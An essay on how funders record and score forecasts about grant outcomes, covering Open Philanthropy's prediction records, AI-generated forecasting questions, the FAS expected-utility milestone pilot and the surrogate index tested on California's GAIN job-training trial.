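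Another possibility is that some long-range questions are no harder than short-range ones. The difficulty of predicting what a study will find depends on the science, and it makes little difference whether the team takes one year or three. That could explain a flat graph for research grants, but it wouldn't apply to predictions about whether governments will act on the findings, because more elections and rival studies can intervene in three years than in one.

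The long-range sample must also be small. The record starts in 2016, and a four-year prediction could have come due by March 2022 only if an officer wrote it by March 2018. Very few of the predictions, due or not, concerned events decades away. In a fairer test, someone other than the officer would set the questions at every time horizon, as the Good Judgment Project did.

### Time, confidentiality and importance

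The slides for the Oxford talk explain more openly than the published review why better predictions are hard to get. The person who writes a prediction usually resolves it as well, because the claims are so detailed that only the officer, who talks to the grantee, can find out what happened. When the wording is loose, the officer has a good deal of discretion. Suppose the project in the table found 85 advocates, most of them in two countries, and the officer had given a 70% chance to "about 100 geographically diverse" ones. The officer could honestly mark the prediction true, for a Brier score of 0.09, or false, for a score of 0.49.

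Officers also have little time. Prieto writes that Open Philanthropy couldn't force them to use a separate program, or expect them to polish each claim until it was "clairvoyant", meaning clear enough that someone who could see the future would know the answer. Outside help with writing and resolving predictions would save officers time, but write-ups contain confidential information, outsiders would know too little to have much insight, and grantees might resent strangers who pressed them for answers.

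GiveWell (2024) partly got around this problem by putting some of its published forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, to get outside views. Comparing several people's forecasts on the same question makes it possible to separate skill from the choice of an easy subject. But GiveWell mostly funds health programs, and it can publish their details more freely than a funder could publish its doubts about a laboratory's director, for example.

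Prieto also notes in the slides that an event's probability is unrelated to its importance, and an average Brier score ignores importance. Suppose that an officer makes ten predictions at 90%. Nine concern hires and reports, and all nine come true. The tenth, that at least one AI company will use the grantee's tool, turns out false. The average score is 0.09, far better than Open Philanthropy's 0.217, even though the grant failed at its most important goal. Metaculus gives more points for popular questions, and betting markets attract more money to questions that people care about, but both methods need many forecasters per question, and Open Philanthropy had one. A funder with only one forecaster could at least have the officer name, before the grant begins, the prediction whose failure would count most against renewal, and report it separately from the average.

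Prieto also reports that some colleagues saw little value in the exercise, partly because the predictions had little connection to decisions. Letting an officer's record affect how much money they may give would strengthen that connection, but Prieto was "very scared" of Goodhart's law. Officers choose and resolve their own predictions, so a record with consequences would give them a reason to do both in their own favor.

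He suggested that officers might spend less time on single grants and more on broad questions of strategy. The question "By 2030, will any government require tests for hidden objectives before a company releases a model?" is relevant to dozens of AI safety grants, so a funder could justify spending a day on its wording. The answer would reveal little about any one grantee, and someone would still have to judge how much it bears on the long-run outcome.

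### The Long-Term Future Fund's objection

The Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants for work on AI and other long-term risks until it closed in 2026, did not usually record forecasts. Asked why, one of its managers blamed the time it takes to agree on wording. He had tried to use forecasts in his own work on LessWrong, a discussion website. He found that five fairly argumentative people took a long time to agree on wording that made sense to all of them, and that he needed at least five to ten hours to produce a set of forecasts useful for judging the site's performance.

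The person who had asked replied that the managers didn't need to agree. Each could write their own version, others could forecast whichever versions they liked, and the fund could discard any that turned out to be badly worded. This would avoid arguments, but it wouldn't reduce the time required, since the manager needed five to ten hours for forecasts about his own website. Discarding questions afterwards is also risky, because people notice a question's flaws more easily when its answer is embarrassing. The fund would have to decide beforehand what counts as a flaw.

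Whether five to ten hours is too long to spend on a set of forecasts depends on the size of the grant. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Over 2,000 working hours, that is $15,000 an hour, so in the time the forecasts take, the grantmaker could on average have moved $75,000 to $150,000. That is about 1% of a $10 million grant, but more than the full amount of a $50,000 grant to a single researcher. One of the fund's managers similarly concluded that forecasts might make sense for larger grants whose main uncertainties were easy to put into words.

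Another participant proposed a forecast that would take about a minute: "24 months from now, will I still be very excited about this grant?" The same question could apply after 12 months or ten years. Unlike a count of hires, it takes importance into account, and it would show whether managers tend to be too optimistic. Because people can talk themselves into staying excited, the participant preferred to forecast whether a trusted outsider who would know about the project anyway would rate it at least 7 out of 10. This resembles Open Philanthropy's Berkeley forecast but improves on it, because the fund names the judge and sets the threshold in advance. But a judge the managers trust is likely to share their enthusiasms, and even ten years later would have to guess what would have happened without the grant.

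The fund did score each grant from −5 to +5, where 0 meant no impact. One manager wanted to use these scores to check whether grants that divided the managers later turned out better than grants they all mildly liked. If they did, the fund should let a single enthusiast approve a grant. Milestone predictions would not answer that question, and the scores would answer it only with some later judgment of each grant's success.

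*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, written in 2026 by a former top-ranked player on a prediction site, made a broader objection. It argued that effective altruist funders had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. One reply was that every grant already implies a forecast that the grantee will accomplish something, so it is better to make the forecast explicit. That is true, but it doesn't show that writing the forecast down is worth ten hours of a grantmaker's time.

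### AI systems that write and resolve questions

If wording the questions takes the most effort, AI may be able to reduce it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built with funding from Coefficient Giving, that writes and resolves forecasting questions. AI agents with web access turned 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, into 14,073 questions. Other agents then rated each question on quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it. The system kept only questions with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, leaving 1,499, or about one in nine. After the events, three copies of an agent resolved each question separately, and a different model broke ties.

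An experienced forecaster checked 100 of the questions by hand. Three had no available answer and should have been cancelled. The AI resolvers made four mistakes, two of which were failures to cancel those questions. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 3.9% of the questions need cancelling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, and that the resolvers are wrong about 4.9% of the time.

Even an error rate near 5% in resolving predictions would matter to a funder. If an officer is perfectly calibrated on a set of 95% claims and the resolver gets one answer in twenty wrong at random, the record will show that about 90% of the events happened, and the officer will look overconfident.

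Other studies suggest handing only the clear cases to AI. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested how well three older or smaller language models could resolve 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a betting exchange. Combining their votes gave the right answer 83% of the time. When all three agreed with high confidence, as they did on 47% of the questions, they were right 98% of the time, so a person would need to check only the rest. When the models debated their answers first, accuracy fell to about 76%, because confident models that were wrong led others to abandon correct answers. A funder that uses a panel of human experts might therefore collect their ratings before they talk to each other.

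AI would be even more useful if it could spot a badly worded question before anyone forecasts it. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration? (2026)* examined disputes on Polymarket, another betting site, and found that language models were poor at predicting which questions people would dispute but reliable at judging disputes once they arose. Traders also dispute questions because they have money at stake, so this result may understate how well a model can detect vague wording.

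These systems have an easier task than a grant officer, because almost all of their questions concern public events. Checking an answer by hand took 13 minutes on average in the study by Bosse and colleagues. At that pace, one person could have settled the 602 due predictions that Open Philanthropy's officers had not marked true or false in about 130 hours if the answers had been public, but they were in the grantees' files and memories. The agents were also weak at confirming that an obscure event had not happened. They got a question about additions to an American sanctions list wrong because they treated a lack of search results as proof. Many uptake predictions pose the same difficulty, including the earlier example of a company that might quietly hold back a model because of a safety test.

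The filter also favors easy claims. It discards any question that an agent could not be almost certain of resolving, and the questions that survived all came due within about three months. Outside forecasters who rated a sample of them judged 17% trivial or uninteresting and another 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future (2025)* started with 1,000 AI-written questions and kept 302 after filters for answerability and dates and a final check by hand.

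*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters (2025)* points out that questions written from news articles are biased toward things that happened, because an article about an event prompts questions about it. A funder that asked an AI system to write predictions from a grantee's progress report would introduce the same bias and make its record look better than it is. To avoid this, the system would have to work from the grant proposal, before the results are known.

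Even with those limits, AI could save some time. In a few minutes, a model could read a grant write-up, propose twenty dated claims and flag that "geographically diverse" needs a definition. Coefficient Giving's staff already use AI agents for research, and its *How we use AI to speed up our work* quotes a biosecurity researcher who reports working five to ten times faster. But the fund manager probably spent most of his five to ten hours deciding which results would change his mind about the project, and he would still have to decide that if a model gave him twenty well-worded claims. Choosing among twenty might even take him longer than writing three.

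### Coefficient Giving in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, has apparently published no update of the 2022 figures. In *New Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) says he joined Open Philanthropy in August 2023 to lead its grants for forecasting research and its internal forecasting. Prieto later joined him full-time. The resulting Forecasting Fund closed on March 30, 2026, but Coefficient Giving still makes some forecasting grants through other funds. It still says its grantmakers often make probabilistic predictions about grant outcomes.

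Shortly before the closure, the fund sought help with the problem shown in the 2022 data. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited researchers to build tools that break a vague question, such as "What will be the overall effect of X?", into smaller ones that people can measure and forecast. It describes this as especially important for catastrophic risks, where feedback is rare or slow. Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications on February 7, 2026, and later that month told applicants that it would fund fewer projects than planned.

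The organization's routine contact with grantees would make some predictions easy to resolve. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, most grantees don't have to write formal reports, but the officer usually asks for an update about every six months, by phone or with a form. An AI system could compare these updates with the original predictions and refer only unclear cases to the officer. Grantees would not need to see the predictions, so they would feel no pressure to meet the exact wording.

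Some officers now agree on the standard of success with the grantee instead. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), Trevor Levin, who makes AI governance grants, describes a call with a grantee "to align on success criteria for their project". Early in an investigation, he also asks what evidence would be most likely to change his mind and then looks for it, for instance by calling an expert for fifteen minutes about a proposal in a field he doesn't know. This habit favors evidence that matters to the decision, which Open Philanthropy's prediction table did not. If Levin added a probability and a date to each agreed criterion, he would have resolvable predictions for very little extra work, though the grantee would have helped choose them and would know exactly what the funder planned to count.

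## Milestones with impact scored later: the Federation of American Scientists pilot

In fall 2023 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank in Washington, worked with Metaculus to try a method that records both what would count as success and how important it would be. FAS asked scientists to forecast whether proposed research projects would reach certain milestones, and what impact score a panel of experts would later give each milestone. Success criteria agreed between a grant officer and a grantee, as in Levin's approach, don't record importance, and neither did Open Philanthropy's prediction table.

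The method builds on an idea from the economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan. Grant reviewers usually give a proposal a single overall score. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) explain in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that a reviewer who sees a small chance of a breakthrough will probably give a low score, which makes the project look the same as a dull one that is almost sure to work. Franzoni and Stephan wanted reviewers to state the value and probability of each possible outcome separately. A formula would then combine these into the project's expected utility, the sum of the outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. FAS turned those judgments into dated forecasts that somebody could check.

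### What the reviewers forecast

Wu's *Predicting Progress* reports on the FAS pilot, which used five life-science proposals for "focused research organizations", nonprofit groups that would each spend $50 million over five years on one technical problem that neither universities nor companies have much reason to tackle. The proposals on the Metaculus tournament page included one to reduce antibiotic resistance in fish farming and one to map how neurons respond to one another. FAS recruited 20 experts to review one proposal each, and 19 finished, so each proposal received three to six reviews.

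FAS and the scientists behind each proposal agreed on two milestones, one that the scientists felt confident of reaching and one that was more ambitious. Reviewers answered three questions about each milestone:

1. If the proposal gets its funding by 2025, will the team reach the milestone before 2031?
2. What average score for scientific impact will a panel give the achievement in 2032?
3. What average score for social impact will the panel give it?

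That makes 30 questions in all. Reviewers couldn't see one another's answers until the deadline had passed.

The impact scale runs from 1 to 10, and each extra point doubles the impact, so an 8 means eight times the impact of a 5. FAS chose this scale because a small number of research projects have far more influence than the rest. It also asked a small group of life scientists to score the average R01, a standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) worth $1 million to $2 million, to give reviewers a common reference point. The scores averaged 5.2 for scientific impact and 3.1 for social impact.

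### From scores to expected utility

The calculation first turns each score back into an amount of impact by raising 2 to the power of the score. The utility *u* of a milestone is the average of its scientific and social amounts:

*u* = (2^scientific score + 2^social score) ÷ 2

The next step depends on how the two milestones relate. If the second includes everything in the first, the milestones are sequential, and the expected utility is

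*u*₁*P*₁ + (*u*₂ − *u*₁)*P*₂,

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the chances of reaching them. The subtraction stops the value of the first milestone from counting twice. For proposal 1, the reviewers' average forecasts give:

- First milestone: (2^7.83 + 2^7.35) ÷ 2 ≈ 195, with an 80% chance.
- Second milestone: (2^8.22 + 2^8.25) ÷ 2 ≈ 301, with a 41% chance.
- Expected utility: 195 × 0.80 + (301 − 195) × 0.41 ≈ 200.
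- Back on the ten-point scale: log₂ 200 ≈ 7.64.

If reviewers score each milestone on its own, the expected utility is *u*₁*P*₁ + *u*₂*P*₂. This holds even when one milestone depends on the other, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

Anyone reusing the method should check the published formulas, because some contain errors. The web version of the method paper, Wu and Dworkin's *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (2023), has a plus sign where the sequential formula needs a minus. That would give proposal 1 an expected utility of 360, more than the 301 it would be worth if success were certain. For milestones with separate scores, both the method paper and Wu's report subtract an extra term, (*u*₁ + *u*₂) times the chance of reaching both, so a project certain to reach both milestones would have an expected utility of zero.

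The table applies the corrected formulas to all five proposals. The totals are approximate because they start from average scores. Wu's report instead averages the reviewers' utilities, which gives somewhat higher totals, but it does not list them.

| Proposal | First milestone (chance; scientific, social score) | Second milestone (chance; scientific, social score) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
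| 1 | 80%; 7.83, 7.35 | 41%; 8.22, 8.25 | 200 |
| 2 | 88%; 6.41, 3.72 | 36%; 8.21, 7.62 | 114 |
| 3 | 68%; 7.07, 6.45 | 34%; 8.20, 7.50 | 118 |
| 4 | 72%; 6.58, 3.92 | 47%; 7.06, 4.19 | 49 or 76 |
| 5 | 55%; 7.14, 2.37 | 40%; 6.66, 2.25 | 61 |

Converting the scores to amounts of impact before multiplying them by probabilities can change which project ranks higher. The method paper, as written, multiplies the probability by the score itself, so a 10% chance of a 10 comes to 1 and ranks below a certain 2, which comes to 2. If the scores are converted first, the 10% chance of a 10 comes to about 102 and the certain 2 comes to 4.

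Averaging amounts also gives enthusiasts a lot of weight. If one reviewer scores a milestone 2 and another scores it 8, the average score is 5, or 32 units of impact, but the average amount is 130 units, which is a score of about 7. FAS wanted something like this, because in ordinary peer review one very negative score can sink a proposal that everyone else likes. However, *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) found that enthusiastic scores were often wrong. It compared 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, with the later publications and citations of the projects that won grants. Only scores from reviewers who knew the subject well predicted results. Even these experts were accurate mainly when they disliked a proposal and made large errors when they loved one, so the doubling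 scale gives the most weight to the least reliable scores.

Reviewers also probably didn't use the scale as FAS intended. Based on the survey scores, an average R01 is worth about 23 units. Proposal 1, the best of the five, is worth about nine times as much but would cost 25 to 50 times as much. These organizations may be poor value, but it is more likely that reviewers scored them by overall impression. The scale had a word for each number, and 8 was "transformative", which sounds high enough for an excellent project. A reviewer who expected a project to have 50 times the scientific impact of an average R01 would have had to score it 10.8, which is above the top of the scale.

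### Milestones that a team could meet in letter only

A few reviewers complained that a team could technically reach some milestones without achieving their purpose. One milestone was to screen tens of thousands of genes from phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and "publish promising new interactions for the field to study". It had no standard for "promising", so a team that published one weak result could claim success.

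Wu notes that a loophole raises the chance of reaching a milestone but lowers the average impact of reaching it. Suppose a team has a 40% chance of doing what the milestone intends, worth 256 units (a score of 8), and a further 30% chance of meeting only the wording, worth 16 units (a score of 4). A careful reviewer would estimate a 70% chance and an average impact of about 153 units, for an expected utility of 107. That is close to the 102 that the milestone would get without the loophole, so the loophole does little harm. But a reviewer who includes the loophole only in the probability will multiply 70% by 256 and get 179.

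The reviewer who raised the problem suggested splitting the phage milestone into five steps: make the library of genes, confirm that the genes work under screening conditions, test them against 20 standard phages, publish, and share the library with other laboratories. This makes the milestone much harder to fudge, and a funder could also see how far a team got before it failed. However, with three forecasts for each step, the milestone would need 15 answers instead of the current three.

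A milestone can also be worded too tightly if it prescribes the method. The fish-farming milestone was to adapt a technology to one disease-causing strain of bacteria in a 300-gallon aquarium and cut antibiotic resistance by 90%. The team could choose the strain and how to deliver the treatment, and a reviewer noted that the team could switch strains if the first proved too hard to reach. Wu counts this as useful flexibility, which it is if any strain would adequately test the technology. But if only two or three strains matter to fish farmers, the free choice of strain is another loophole, and the milestone should list those strains.

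### Proposal 4 and the order of milestones

Proposal 4 concerned *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that neuroscientists often study. Its first milestone was a tool that could stimulate the worm's neurons and record from all of them at once. The second was a computer model that could predict how every neuron responds when one is stimulated, explaining more than 80% of the variation (an R² above 0.8).

FAS first classed these milestones as sequential, because the model requires the tool. But one reviewer gave the model a lower scientific score than the tool, which makes no sense if the model's score includes the tool's value. The reviewer explained that a model meeting the milestone would not do much for our understanding of the brain. The R² threshold was precise and easy to check, but the reviewer thought it missed the purpose of the work.

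The confusion affects the ranking. If the reviewers' scores for the model include the tool, proposal 4 has an expected utility of about 49 and comes last. If they scored the model alone, it has about 76 and beats proposal 5. Nobody had explained to the reviewers whether to include the tool, and a funder's choice between the two proposals would have depended on it.

Wu recommends starting every later milestone in a sequence with "Complete milestone 1 and…", and either telling reviewers how the milestones relate or letting them decide. Any funder that forecasts a chain of results could easily do the same. In the invented grant for a test of hidden objectives, for example, the prediction that two developers will use the test already implies that the team released it, so a reviewer should know whether the value of that use includes the value of the release.

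### The trouble with "social impact"

Reviewers found social impact the hardest thing to forecast. They wanted more guidance on what it meant and whether it included indirect effects. The instructions described it as progress on important social problems and suggested optional measures, including lives saved, the cost of illness prevented, years of employment and economic output.

Two people who agree on the facts could give the same milestone a 3 and an 8 because one thinks of lives saved and the other thinks of jobs. Such disagreements are worse for basic research, because nearly all of its benefits are indirect. A tool for recording worm neurons, for example, has almost no social impact unless scorers count indirect effects, such as the possibility that it will one day help to treat brain diseases.

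Wu lets each funder define "social impact", which is reasonable since funders want different things, but each funder must choose a definition. A funder that cares about AI risk could replace the term with "how much this result will have improved developers' ability to detect dangerous behavior in their models before release". Everyone would then be assessing the same thing, though the answer would still be a matter of judgment.

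### Who should write the milestones

Wu and Dworkin say the applicants, the reviewers, or the program manager who runs the grant competition could write the forecast questions. FAS took the manager's role and let the applicants edit and approve the final wording.

Wu argues against letting applicants write milestones alone, because they could game the process. An applicant gains from a vague milestone if reviewers raise its probability to allow for loopholes but score its impact as if it meant the ambitious version. The vagueness may also be unintentional, since scientists who have spent years on a project may not notice how many things "promising" could mean.

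Reviewers would spot loopholes more easily, but they have little time, and if each writes a different milestone, the funder cannot average their forecasts. They could agree on the wording as a group, but that would require another meeting. The remaining option is for the program manager to write the milestones, which requires knowing the field well enough to imagine the easiest way to meet each one.

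FAS also separated jobs that Open Philanthropy usually gave to one person. FAS wrote the milestones, outside experts made the forecasts, and a later panel was to score the results. This makes bias less likely. It is expensive for a small grant, but FAS was dealing with requests for $50 million.

### Asking a panel in 2032

The first question about each milestone has a yes-or-no answer, but the impact questions don't, so Wu and Dworkin proposed that experts score the finished project. This lets a funder ask about importance without waiting for the final effect. The Federation of American Scientists had a particular reason to want that. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, it criticized earlier forecasting tournaments run for US intelligence agencies because their organizers had picked questions that were easy to write and settle, at the expense of relevance to policy.

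But the reviewers were forecasting the panel's opinion. A reviewer who thinks a milestone deserves a 9 but expects the panel to give it a 6 should write 6. That 6 then goes into the expected utility, so the proposal scores lower because of a mistake the reviewer expects the panel to make. A funder could ask for both numbers, using the reviewer's own score to choose between proposals and the forecast of the panel's score to check accuracy. The forecast would then test how well reviewers know their colleagues as much as how well they understand the research.

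The panel would also have to forecast, because its instructions were to consider "current and expected long-term" impact, and a milestone reached in 2030 would be only two years old in 2032. For research that takes decades to matter, the panel would replace a forecast made before the project with a better-informed one made after it. The later forecast is useful as long as people don't mistake it for a measurement of the actual effect.

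Panelists also disagree with each other, and so do panels. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) cites studies that found no agreement between reviewers who scored the same grant proposal. Finished work should be easier to score, but probably not by enough to remove the problem. The scientists who rated the average R01 gave scientific scores of 5.2 ± 1.5. If the 1.5 is a standard deviation, and panelists differ by as much, two panels of five will typically differ by about one point. One point on this scale is a factor of two, so a reviewer could appear to have overestimated a project's impact twofold because of who sat on the panel.

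Standards can also drift between the forecast and the panel. Scientists in 2032 may expect more from a five-year project than scientists did in 2023, and hindsight may make a success look obvious or a fashionable result look more important than it is. One reviewer suggested that everyone first score a baseline, such as an average grant. FAS could ask the 2032 panel to score the same baseline. If the panel gave the average R01 a 4 instead of a 5.2, FAS would know to add about a point to the panel's other scores before comparing them with the forecasts.

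The tournament's deadlines did not match, even though it was run with professional question writers. The probability question was whether the team would reach the milestone "before 2031", while the scoring guide told reviewers to consider its impact if the team reached it "before 2030". A panel would have to decide how to treat a milestone reached in June 2030.

### A resolution council for AI questions

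Forecasters of AI have proposed a more permanent version of the panel. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, words many of its questions in terms of a "resolution council", a group that would give its best estimate where no official source exists. One question is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. According to the list, China probably won't disclose this, so the question resolves to the council's estimate. Another question is when an AI will first write a paper that a good humanities journal *could* publish. Experts can judge this without a journal having to accept the paper.

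The invented grant's prediction about a changed release decision misses any decision that a company doesn't explain. A council could fix this by letting the grant predict, "In January 2032, the council's median estimate of how many releases the five developers delayed, restricted or canceled because of the test will be at least one." Members who had talked to the companies' staff could make that estimate even if no company had made a public statement.

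The members best placed to answer would often be employees of the developers, or friends of the team that built the test. The funder could publish the members' interests and exclude the grantee's collaborators, but in a small field, excluding them might leave members who know little more than what newspapers report.

A council is only useful if its members will know more than the forecasters did. By 2040, a council should have satellite images, budgets and chip sales to help it estimate Chinese spending. The list also includes a question about the risk of extinction or permanent takeover from the first training run at least ten times the size of GPT-4's, but notes that a council "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters" about this. If the run ended without a catastrophe, the council would learn little more than that the risk was not 100%. Forecasters would then be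 predicting what a few experts will believe, and could do well by reading the experts' blogs.

Drift is a bigger problem for long-lived councils than for the FAS panel. The list includes the council's estimates of the computing power used in the largest training run at several dates up to 2050, and the members serving in 2025 are unlikely to still be serving in 2050. Each new council could re-estimate its predecessor's last figure, so that forecasters could tell whether a change in the estimates came from changes in AI or from the new membership.

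### Whether any of the questions can still resolve

Every question in the FAS pilot was conditional on a funder backing the proposal by 2025. FAS doesn't make grants. It had collected the proposals for its campaign for focused research organizations, and they were not written as grant applications. No funder appears to have given any of the five proposals the $50 million by the deadline, and Metaculus's tournament page shows no resolutions.

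If that is right, none of the 30 questions can resolve. Another laboratory might build the worm-recording tool by 2030, but that would not count, because the question was about what the team would do with the money. Partial support would be ambiguous too, since the wording doesn't specify how much money counts as funding.

Even with full funding, some of the impact questions would have gone unanswered, because the panel could score a milestone only if the team had reached it. By the reviewers' probabilities, the teams would be expected to reach between five and six of the ten milestones, which would give answers to about 11 of the 20 impact questions. Those answers would all be about milestones that teams reached, so FAS could never have checked whether reviewers overrated the impact of the milestones that teams missed.

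This matters because checking forecasts was one of the main reasons for using them. Wu (2023), in *Risk and Reward in Peer Review*, hoped that scoring would make reviewers more accurate over time and show whether a committee tends to be too negative. The pilot could only test whether scientists could fill in the form, and they did so without extra help. Apart from complaints about the proposals themselves, two-thirds of them either liked the process or thought it worth pursuing. But those complaints were serious, because the proposals were only two to four pages long, even with FAS's additions, and several reviewers felt they were guessing.

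A funder could avoid this problem by forecasting on grants it will actually make. Wu suggests that NIH or the National Science Foundation add the questions to ordinary review panels without using the answers in funding decisions. Program officers would check the milestones when the projects ended. Questions about rejected proposals would still lapse unless the funder asked whether *anyone* would reach the milestone by the date. That wording would also let the funder compare funded and unfunded proposals.

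### Later trials

Wu and Dworkin wrote in November 2023 that Franzoni and Stephan were trying their own version with Novo Nordisk. Six months earlier, Stephan and Franzoni (2023) had said in *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* that nobody had yet used the approach in peer review. The collaboration began with a $725,614 grant from the Sloan Foundation (2021), which lists three projects: a study of Novo Nordisk's past reviews, experiments with different kinds of panels, and trials that leave part of the selection to chance. The study of past reviews produced the finding about overenthusiastic experts. Franzoni and Stephan have apparently published no results from a trial of expected utility at Novo Nordisk.

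*Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Bento et al., 2025) describes a separate, planned trial to compare the two kinds of review form directly, using 133 proposals with four reviewers each. Three reviewers use the funder's standard form. The fourth lists the project's possible outcomes, with a value from 0 to 10 and a probability for each, before filling in the standard form. The researchers will rank the proposals both ways and see which ones would have won. Data collection was due to end in December 2025, and no results seem to be public yet.

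One weakness of the design is that the fourth reviewer to join always gets the new form. People who agree late may be busier or less interested than those who agree early, and that could explain any difference in scores. The trial also compares only which proposals would be selected with each form, and doesn't follow the projects to find out which form led to better choices.

Franzoni has since found a way to score reviewers without waiting several years. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) describes a plan to randomly assign biomedical scientists a proposal either close to their own research or further from it, and ask them to predict the project's results. The researchers would then compare the predictions with the project's publications, citations, media and policy mentions, and clinical collaborations. The trial was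 to last only a few months, so the projects must already have produced their results. *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026) gives mid-March 2026 as the planned end date. Franzoni and Stanaj don't seem to have reported the findings.

An AI safety funder could do the same with its old grants. It could remove the names from proposals it received in 2019, ask today's reviewers to forecast what came of them, and score the answers the same week. It would need reviewers who don't already know what happened, which rules out many of the best-informed ones, and a language model would probably have been trained on the papers. The funder would also need a record of each grant's results, which it may not have, for the same reasons that so many of Open Philanthropy's predictions went unresolved.

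## Can early results stand in for late ones? California's GAIN job-training program

A panel that scores a milestone in 2032 would still have to guess how much the milestone will matter later. A funder can replace that guess with an estimate if older records follow people from a similar milestone to the final outcome. Medical researchers do something like this when they judge a cancer treatment by whether it shrinks tumors, because waiting to see who survives would take years. They call tumor size a surrogate, an early measurement used to estimate a later effect.

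Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combined several surrogates into a single prediction of a late outcome. They tested the method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a 1980s California program that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomized trial had followed GAIN participants for nine years, so the researchers could estimate the nine-year effect from the early data alone and compare that estimate with the measured effect.

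### How the method works

The method needs two datasets. The trial shows who was in the program and how they did early on, but not their late outcomes. The past records cover other people and show both early and late results. The analyst then does three things:

1. Use the past records to learn a rule that predicts the late outcome from the early results.
2. Apply the rule to everyone in the trial.
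3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treated group's.

With one early measure and a straight-line rule, this comes to

*late effect* = *γ* × (*S*₁ − *S*₀),

where *γ* is how much the late outcome rises with the early measure in the past records, and *S*₁ and *S*₀ are the early averages for the treated and control groups.

Suppose a ministry wants to know how a training scheme will affect the share of the next nine years that people spend in work, but knows only who has a job after 18 months. In the past records, people with a job at 18 months worked for 60% of the nine years and everyone else worked for 20%, so *γ*, the difference, is 0.40. In the trial, 50% of the treated group and 35% of the control group have a job at 18 months. The rule predicts that the groups will work for 40% and 34% of the nine years, so the estimated effect is 6 percentage points.

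The ministry could then write an impact prediction that resolves early: "By December 31, 2028, our published formula, applied to employment records 18 months after enrollment, will estimate that the scheme raises nine-year employment by at least 4 points (65%)." It would have to choose the formula and the records in advance, because otherwise an analyst could try several formulas and report the one that gave the best result.

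### Two assumptions, and how they fail

Let *W* be 1 for people in the program and 0 for the control group. *S* is the early results, *Y* is the late outcome, *X* is background facts such as age and previous earnings, and *P* is the dataset a person comes from. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "given".

The **surrogacy** assumption, *W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*, is that the program affects the late outcome only through the early measures. If two people in the trial have the same background (*X*) and early results (*S*), knowing which of them was in the program (*W*) doesn't help predict their late outcomes (*Y*).

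The comparability assumption is that the link between early and late results is the same in the trial as in the past records (*P* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*).

The method also requires a fair comparison between the treated and control groups, which random assignment provides.

Surrogacy fails in the example if the scheme also teaches bookkeeping, which helps people get work from the fourth year onward whether or not they had a job at 18 months. If that adds 4 points, the true effect is 10 points, but the method still gives 6. Surrogacy also fails if the scheme hurries people into jobs and they give up courses that would have helped them later. If that takes away 8 points, the scheme lowers employment by 2 points, but the method still gives a gain of 6.

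The two datasets look the same in all three cases, so no analysis of them could reveal the mistake. Athey and colleagues prove more generally that nobody can test the assumptions without late outcomes from the trial itself.

Surrogacy also fails if something unrecorded affects both the early and the late result. Motivated people, for example, may find jobs sooner and keep them longer. Part of the 40-point gap in the past records would then reflect motivation, and a job that someone got only because of the scheme would improve the late result by less than 40 points.

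Comparability would fail if most jobs in the trial's county were seasonal. If an early job there raised later employment by only 20 points, the true effect would be 3 points, half the estimate.

### How close the estimate came in GAIN

The research organization MDRC ran the GAIN trial in six counties. Athey and colleagues treated Riverside County as the trial, with 4,405 people in the program and 1,040 controls. They took the past records from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the program there. The early measures were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in each quarter. The late outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters.

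The program raised that average by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The table compares the surrogate index with a simpler approach that assumes the average effect so far will last.

| Quarters of early data | Surrogate index (points) | Assuming the effect so far lasts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| 24 | 6.4 | 8.5 |

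With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year effect on employment. It was also close for earnings, at $239 a quarter against a measured $249. The simpler approach estimated almost twice the true effect on employment because the program's advantage faded. A milestone prediction such as "after 18 months, employment will be at least 10 points higher in the treated group" would have come true and left the ministry far too optimistic about the long-term effect.

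The match is a little less impressive than it looks. The first six quarters are part of the nine-year average and, by the table's figures, account for about 30% of the total effect, so the index had to predict only the rest. Some of the agreement at six quarters may also be luck. With all 36 quarters of data, the index should reproduce the measured effect exactly, but the published figure is 5.8, so details of the calculation can evidently move the estimate by half a point. An analyst working at the time would not have known to stop at six quarters, because the index had risen every quarter until then and was clearly level only by the third year.

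Because the later data existed, the researchers could check the assumptions directly. They first compared Riverside participants with controls who had the same background and early record. With one quarter of early records, participants' later employment was 5.2 points higher than that of the matching controls, so the early measures did not capture all of the program's effect. With six quarters, the gap was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

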